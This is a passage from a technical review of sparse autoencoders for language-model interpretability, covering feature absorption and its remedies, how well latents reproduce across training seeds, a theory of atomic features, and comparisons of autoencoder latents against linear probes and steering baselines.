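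A meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents to choose that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

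The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent with the most similar latent from the ordinary autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Latents in the wide dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from the concepts of a narrower one. Absorption would explain the first letters in the examples, since a latent tied to the word "Einstein" can absorb the feature for words starting with E.

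This is good evidence that the latents can be divided, but weaker evidence that the model's own features can be. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so it left much of each latent undescribed. The model could also have a single feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany, and the second autoencoder would decompose that feature in much the same way.

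### Remedies for absorption

Matryoshka autoencoders discourage absorption because each inner group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself. If an early latent for female names stops firing on "Lily", a "Lily" latent outside the group can't reduce that group's reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues observed this in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, but in an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily". A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 kept a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily", alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

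But the inner groups are also small dictionaries, so hedging affects them more. Absorption subtracts the narrower feature from the broad latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two by giving the inner groups' errors less weight. Autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B that weighted each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one did better on splitting, sparse probing and TPP than ordinary or standard Matryoshka autoencoders. Chanin later found in an audit that TPP was unreliable, so the main evidence for this change is the improvement in splitting and sparse probing.

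**Orthogonality penalties** push latents' directions apart. In the earlier example, the absorbing "short" latent has a similarity of 0.71 to the S latent, whereas the correct one has a similarity of 0. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises each latent's squared similarity to its nearest neighbour, searching only within random blocks of 8,192 latents to save compute. The penalty could also separate directions that the model itself places close together. For example, seven features evenly spaced around a circle, like idealised days of the week, have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours.

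Jin and colleagues try to make the penalty more selective by considering how similar latents fire across a whole batch. They square each latent's strengths, add them up over the batch, and take the square root. Suppose nine words contain only the S feature and one contains both S and "short". The penalty is √10 + 1, or 4.16, for separate latents and √9 + √2, or 4.41, for absorption, so it is lower for the correct solution. If only one word contained S alone and nine contained both, the penalty would be lower for absorption. The condition for the penalty to work held in 88% of the absorption pairs they examined.

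**Masked training** changes the text instead of the loss. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30% of tokens with "..." before the language model read them, to break up patterns of words that occur together. It isn't obvious why this would help with first letters, because every remaining "short" still starts with S. Any benefit would have to come from changes in the surrounding context.

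The table shows the main results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The baselines and settings differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Width and L0 | Change in absorption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | 65K, 40 | Rate falls from 0.49 to 0.05 | Explained variance falls from 72% to 70%; training takes about 50% longer |
| Orthogonality penalty | 65K, 70 | Rate falls by 65% | Slightly lower explained variance than BatchTopK; little extra compute |
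| Masking, added to Matryoshka | 4K, 20 | Score rises from 90.8 to 94.6 (higher is better) | Explained variance falls from 53.5% to 53.1% |

Matryoshka has the largest measured effect. It also reduced splitting, using one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But its advantage may depend on the set-up, since *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an average absorption rate of 0.25 for a Matryoshka autoencoder. The orthogonality penalty also reduced composition by 15%, and autoencoders trained with it explained about 2 percentage points more variance than Matryoshka. Masking helped less consistently. It improved absorption scores at every L0 tested in Pythia-160M, but slightly worsened them in Gemma at an L0 of 80 or 160, where there was little absorption to remove.

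### Whether splitting is a defect

Concepts form hierarchies, so a wider dictionary with latents for algebra and geometry may simply describe mathematics in more detail. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call plain splitting "not necessarily problematic". In one Gemma Scope dictionary, they found separate latents for words starting with uppercase L and lowercase l. The two are easy to identify, and a classifier using both recovers the broader concept. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* also supports this view of splitting, with evidence from two embedding models that autoencoders recover features at each level of a hierarchy.

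Bussmann and colleagues object that the broad concept may be the one the model uses. If the model's computation depends on whether a token is punctuation, a dictionary with latents only for commas, full stops and question marks hides that fact, even though it loses no information. Which view is right depends on the concept. For first letters, the removal experiment on "short" supports the objection, because the model's answer depended on the shared S direction. For many other concepts, nobody has shown that the model uses the broad version. A theory discussed in the next section predicts that broad latents return in very wide dictionaries, which would make splitting matter less.

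Real hierarchy doesn't justify absorption, however. If "short" implies "starts with S", both latents should fire. After splitting, a user has to find and combine several latents, but an absorbed latent looks complete yet fails on cases its description gives no reason to exclude. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues consider this a particular risk for anyone who relies on a latent to detect bias or deception.

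## Whether a second training run finds the same features

Splitting and absorption depend on a dictionary's width and L0. A stricter check holds both constant, along with the language model and the text, and changes only the seed, which sets the autoencoder's random starting point. The seed can't affect the language model's own units, so if two seeds lead to different latents, at least one dictionary must lack some of those units or contain something else.

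Agreement between training runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement only as a prerequisite for recovering the true features, because two runs can learn the same wrong latents. For example, when L0 is too low, training favours latents that blend correlated features, whatever the seed.

Runs will also agree if they start from the same dictionary. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal autoencoders, a design from vision research, to the runs' identical starting dictionaries. Their agreement was therefore not evidence that training converges on the same features.

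### How researchers match latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across runs. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

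Chance alone almost never produces a similarity of 0.7. Among 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the closest to any given direction has a similarity of only about 0.15. But 0.7 still allows an angle of 45 degrees, so two matched latents may not have the same function.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models by removing a latent, separately removing its partner from another run, and comparing the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners. The similarity thresholds that best predicted a pass were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. A decoder similarity of 0.7 is therefore a lenient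 standard, at least for vision models.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different random seeds. Two of these autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. With 131,072 latents and an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%.

Training more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many runs one added.

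Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a researcher who trains one autoencoder will still miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have found.

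The overlap fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries, which helps explain why they found that over 90% of latents recurred.

### Which latents recur

With only a few runs, it is hard to tell a latent that never recurs from one that recurs half the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. On average, a latent in one run had a match in about 75% of the other 95 runs, where a match is a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

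About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

- **Frequency.** Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%.
- **Effect.** Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected the model's loss. Removing a quarter as many stable latents, which roughly equalised the total activity removed, did much more damage.
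- **Content.** Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words starting with "wr". Stable ones more often responded to phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

The directions of the unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents. The main dimensions calculated from one run also described the unstable latents of another run almost as well as that run's own main dimensions did, so the unstable latents were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds divide up the same region of activation space in different ways.

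For example, suppose six latents point in both directions along three perpendicular axes. With three active at a time, they can reproduce any point in the space, and they still can after any rotation. A rotated latent that makes equal angles with the three original axes has a similarity of only 0.58 to the nearest original latent, so it would count as unmatched even though both sets reproduce exactly the same activations.

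This account is plausible, but the region is large. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. They say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

The same test distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, which the average interpretability score does not. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high detection scores.

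The table compares designs in the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The autoencoders in the first two rows have similar fidelity, but the ReLU autoencoder has far fewer unstable latents and uses nearly three times as many latents per token. The autoencoders in the last two rows have equal fidelity, but JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents as TopK. These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's findings on the effects of autoencoder design and of raising k.

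### Why one study found 30% and another 75%

The two figures measure the same kind of quantity, since an average reappearance of 0.75 means that another run matches about 75% of the latents on average. They differ because the researchers trained different sparse autoencoders and defined a match differently.

The matching rule probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of rule to the same dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Just under 10% of latents had a match by decoder direction, but under 2% did when the encoder weights also had to agree. Allowing two latents to match the same partner made little difference, since Gerasimov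 and colleagues found nearly the same matches with one-to-one pairing.

Width also matters. The Llama dictionary had eight times as many latents as the GPT-2 one, so its lower percentage can represent more matches. Thirty percent of its 131,072 latents is about 39,000, while 75% of the GPT-2 dictionary's 16,384 is about 12,000.

**The model's** effect is harder to isolate. Llama 3 8B is far larger than GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose generally found less overlap in larger models, but the width also changed here. The choice between MLP output and residual stream probably doesn't explain the gap, because in GPT-2 the MLP latents overlapped more.

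Some studies report an average similarity instead of a share of latents. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, and shows that TopK autoencoders on a language model can reach an average similarity of 0.80 over all matched pairs. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.8, or two-thirds could be identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.4. If latents count as shared above a threshold of 0.7, the runs would share all their latents in the first case and only 67% in the second.

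Neither 30% nor 75% is therefore a general measure of how reproducible sparse autoencoders are.

### The theory of atomic features

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a list of the features that the model truly uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a true list could exist even though dictionaries differ. Their theory starts from one postulate, that the model's representation of any text x is

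f(x) = Az(x)

Here the columns of A are the directions of M atomic features, and z(x) lists their strengths, of which at most K are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of 2K or fewer nearly cancels out, which makes it possible to recover the strengths from the representation. The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart fails this condition if two features can be present at once, because the three directions add to zero.

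Peng and colleagues prove that, if texts combine the features in enough different ways, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every text exactly with at most K features. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features to describe some texts exactly.

A real autoencoder has too few latents for all the atomic features, so the more useful result is what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is present, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

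pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), where T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

T(m) is the combined frequency of all features except the m most common, and C is a constant that depends on how close the match must be. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. This fits the results on artificial data, where autoencoders recovered mainly the common features.

The guarantee is weak for dictionaries of realistic size. If frequencies fall as 1/i², T(m) is proportional to about 1/m. Even with C = 1, the principle then guarantees only the √m most common features, which is 100 for a dictionary of 10,000 latents and 1,000 for one of a million. Autoencoders recovered a much larger share in Peng and colleagues' simulations. The proof also assumes that the autoencoder may use exactly K latents per text and that training gets close to the lowest possible error.

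The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
2. Autoencoders trained on different data should share the latents for features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain latents for both broad concepts and their narrower cases. A broad latent that disappears as a dictionary grows should return as it grows further.

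The third prediction contradicts the usual view of splitting, in which wider dictionaries only become more fine-grained.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million texts and matched latents by decoder direction, with a threshold of 0.7.

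**The first prediction held for most latents in mid-sized dictionaries.** In the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match at every larger width. These were mostly the common latents, as the theory predicts. The table shows the Gemini results alongside a test with a second seed.

| Width | Matched by a second seed at the same width | Matched at every larger width |
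|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The share of latents that have a match in a run with a different seed falls steeply as dictionary width increases, consistent with Paulo and Belrose's findings. At a width of 32,768, nearly half the latents are unmatched. But the number of matched latents keeps rising, so wider dictionaries add many reproducible latents as well as unstable ones.

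The second prediction was partly correct. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches in another dictionary. For principal components, the figure was typically about 1% and at most 15%. Some pairs of dictionaries shared training text, because one of the collections included the texts of the others.

The choice of training text can determine whether a language model's autoencoder finds an important concept, such as refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that, in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, an autoencoder trained on chat data reconstructed the direction that controls refusals better than one trained on web text. This is compatible with the recovery principle, since refusals are rarer in web text than in chats. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*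 (2024) reports both similarities and differences between two autoencoders for Pythia-70M trained on different text, but the text may not be the cause of the differences, because one autoencoder had 82 times as much training data and half the k.

**The third prediction held, but dictionary width may not be the reason.** Peng and colleagues looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of those words.

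| Width | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad latent on most of those words. Each new latent's direction combined its narrow feature with the general one for "a", much like the absorbing "short" latent described earlier. At a width of 131,072, the broad latent reappeared alongside separate latents for the narrower groups.

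However, Peng and colleagues had also increased k with width, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries a k of 128, the temporary loss disappeared. They suggest that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that too low an L0 produces mixed latents.

Embedding models may also be an easier case than the models in most interpretability research, because they produce one vector per text rather than one per token per layer. Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream to future work.

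### Ways to make runs agree

With more training data, a second run finds more of the same features, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. A BatchTopK autoencoder shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

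These runs may have shared a starting point. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper gives as examples, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent seeds. If they did, the percentages measure how quickly a run settles, not how well different seeds agree. A shared seed may also explain why another group found close matches between Gemma Scope's dictionaries for neighbouring layers, since Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had the same seed.

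More data probably can't eliminate the disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that a run on part of the data will converge on the same latents as a run on all of it, but only if training reaches the best possible dictionary and that dictionary is unique. Neither condition is known to hold for a language model.

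Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. In TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the strictly shared portion of live latents across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left about 90% of the latents dead. At k = 40, one autoencoder with the penalty had 1,699 live latents, compared with 16,384 without it. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary autoencoder of that size to check.

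The penalty also raised the success rate of steering (adding a latent's direction during text generation) from 6% to 13%. These rates exclude latents for which the automated method produced no valid description. There were 115 of these out of 300 with the penalty and none without it.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents for each activation. Across two vision and two language models, separate training runs agreed 18% better on feature directions and 36% better on feature strengths than the average of six standard designs. On artificial data, the method recovered the true features almost perfectly, even with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, where TopK recovered almost none. The search takes more compute than an encoder, and the earlier concern about powerful encoders applies to it too.

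Choi and colleagues also found that methods whose runs agreed more recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. This supports using agreement between runs as a substitute for measuring recovery when the true features are unknown. However, their artificial features occurred independently, so little in the data would have led every run to learn the same blends of features.

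Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of autoencoders from several existing runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents, about the same explained variance, and slightly better scores for probing and interpretability. During training, though, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, so a few such directions seem to help reconstruction.

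### What the two readings dispute

Both sides accept that common latents tend to recur, that many rare ones don't, and that a latent with a convincing description may still not appear in the next run. A single dictionary is therefore only one sample of what the method can find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across seeds among the challenges and failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

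Researchers disagree about why the remaining features differ between runs. If Paulo and Belrose are right, there are many equally good ways to divide up activations, and a larger dictionary only offers more of them. Peng and colleagues think there is one set of atomic features, and that dictionaries differ because they have too few latents or too low an L0.

True features can exist even if separate training runs don't all find them. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 almost always reappeared across seeds, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time, although the data contained both. The atomic theory's guarantee doesn't cover features like these 20, because any three directions in a plane can be combined so that they cancel out.

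Finding a latent again with a second seed does not show that it is atomic. In the narrowest Gemini dictionary, a second seed matched 470 of the 512 latents, but only 303 had matches at every larger width. So at least 167 latents, about a third of the dictionary, recurred at that width but were missing from some wider dictionary. If features are atomic, these latents are blends that both seeds found.

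The two readings differ most clearly on what happens as dictionaries grow. If the atomic theory is right, the number of stable latents should keep rising. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence from residual streams. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, stable latents increased from about 9,200 at a width of 16,384 to 31,600 at 65,536, and no more than 2.4% of latents were unstable at any width. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, doubling the width from 32,768 to 65,536 added only about 2,000 stable latents, while the unstable share rose from 10% to 47%. There may have been no more reproducible features for the Pythia autoencoder to find, or it may have needed more training or a different L0.

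## Whether the latents beat simpler methods on practical tasks

Even a dictionary that changes with the seed could be useful, and researchers can test usefulness without knowing a model's true features. Several such tests in early 2025 went badly for sparse autoencoders. The argument that critics drew from them has two premises:

1. If the latents were the concepts a model really uses, then classifiers built from a few of them should beat simpler methods where labelled examples are few, wrong, or unlike the cases that come later.
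2. They don't.

It would follow that the latents aren't the model's concepts, or at least that current autoencoders haven't found those concepts.

The first premise rests on how easily an ordinary linear probe can overfit. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so a probe trained on 100 examples has far more weights than examples. It can fit almost any labels, even random ones, and may therefore learn accidental patterns. A probe limited to a few latents has much less freedom to do this, and if one of those latents represents the concept in question, the probe needs to learn little more than how to weight it.

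### Probing under difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the second premise on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which ranged from whether a headline had made the front page to whether one sentence follows from another. They took the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For the autoencoders, they trained sparse probes, as in SAEBench, using 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression on the whole activation and four other standard classifiers, including boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

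They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

With so many autoencoders and settings to try, one of them will often beat the baselines on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best score on separate validation data, and checked whether including autoencoder probes among the options improved the test scores.

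- **Ordinary conditions.** With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance fell slightly.
- **Few labels.** With anywhere from 2 to 1,024 examples, adding autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement.
- **Unbalanced classes.** The result was the same when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
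- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data with wrong labels can't identify the best method, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe was no better on average.
- **Shifted data.** In eight tasks, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. The autoencoder probe often did worse than logistic regression.

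One of the shifted tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the test examples, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its English firings alone gave no reason to expect this.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes when it used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the autoencoder probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this comparison favored the autoencoder probes, because the baseline still used only the last token and missed information earlier in the text. Taking the highest value of each residual stream coordinate doesn't fix this, since a single coordinate has no particular meaning. The team therefore trained a baseline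 that learns which tokens to attend to, and the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

Newer autoencoder designs didn't change the result much. Across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly with release date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test and its decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar test on a task directly useful for safety. They trained probes to detect whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Others quoted harmful text for a harmless purpose, such as asking how many words it contained. The final test used sources of requests, jailbreaks and harmless uses of quoted text that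 were absent from the training data.

A linear probe on the residual stream scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit it well and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the final test. Gemma Scope's autoencoders had been trained on little real conversation, so the team trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half of the gap.

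The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which separates the effect of using only a few latents from the effect of information lost in the autoencoder. On familiar kinds of examples, using the reconstruction lowered the score by less than 0.002. On the final test, where the data was different, it lowered the score by 0.048, so the probe went from misranking fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs to about 1 in 20. The autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for the new kind of data.

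This test could not have shown an advantage for the latents, because the linear probe left almost no room for improvement. The latents also helped the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. The team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

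Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough to change course. They also cited defects such as absorption, the lack of convincing successes, and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning. The few successes with clear baselines mostly involved simple concepts. In one, removing latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns in code.

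Despite the decision, the team kept autoencoders as a tool and expected them to help with unexplained model behaviour. It encouraged others to study the method's defects instead of continuing to improve fidelity at a given sparsity. Google released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025.

### What a failed probe proves

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the first premise in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and the answer could be no however good the dictionary is.

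A simple case supports this objection. Suppose that whether a request is harmful depends on the sum of 100 independent, equally important features. A probe that uses 20 of them, from a perfect dictionary, captures only 20% of the variation in that sum, while a linear probe on the whole activation can use all 100. The sparse probe does worse here because the concept is broad, even though every latent is correct.

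Both groups of critics partly conceded the point. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons for their result: harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the dictionary might lack some of the right directions, or it might represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. A member of the DeepMind team told Marks that it would not have been concerning if autoencoder probes had come a close second, but that the size of the gap suggested the latents had missed the right concepts.

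Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on three of the shifted tasks. A language model read descriptions of the eight latents in each probe and ranked them by relevance, putting last those that seemed only accidentally related to the task. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so accidentally related latents were not the main problem. The "living room" latent, for example, was clearly relevant but failed in French.

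The probing results show that someone with labelled examples of a known concept should usually start with a linear probe, but they don't prove that the latents differ from the model's concepts.

### Steering and AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detecting a concept and producing it as separate tasks, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept. The detection test included hard cases in which a related word appears with a different meaning.

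For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a 0 on any of the three gets 0. A method therefore can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly or by ignoring it. Each method's steering strength was chosen for each concept using half of the instructions, and the method was scored on the other half.

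The baselines included a written prompt, several kinds of fine-tuning, and difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
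|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a compact form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the latents' deficit in detection came from their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose the latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to the best methods' scores, but also almost the same as the score from counting words. The texts apparently contained enough telltale words that a method could score well without access to the model's concepts.

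However, choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering. A direction that detects whether a concept is present does not necessarily produce that concept. Linear probes show this even more clearly, since they were among the best methods at detection but steered worse than the latents.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automated descriptions tend to be about individual words rather than abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the autoencoders' poor results. Their supervised alternatives, however, require someone to name the concept first.

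### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If a latent's firings don't reveal whether it will steer a model, researchers can test its effect directly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed an output score that takes one run of the model per latent. They first use the output weights to list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. Then they strongly amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. The score is approximately

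output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

A high output score means that amplifying the latent produces the tokens its direction appears to promote. Arad and colleagues found a latent that fires on the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat the word "school". Another latent, associated with hair, scored 0.81 and led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Latents in early layers mostly reflected the input, and those with high output scores were mostly in later layers.

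Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents with low output scores. The table compares their results with the scores from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, as tested by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
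| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold. But at layer 31, about three-quarters of it was present before they applied the filter, so other differences between the two procedures must explain that part. AxBench also takes each concept from one latent, so leaving out latents probably leaves out their concepts too. If so, the filtered scores cover the concepts that autoencoders handle best, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. The filter is useful for finding latents that can steer, but less so for steering towards a particular concept whose latent fails the test.

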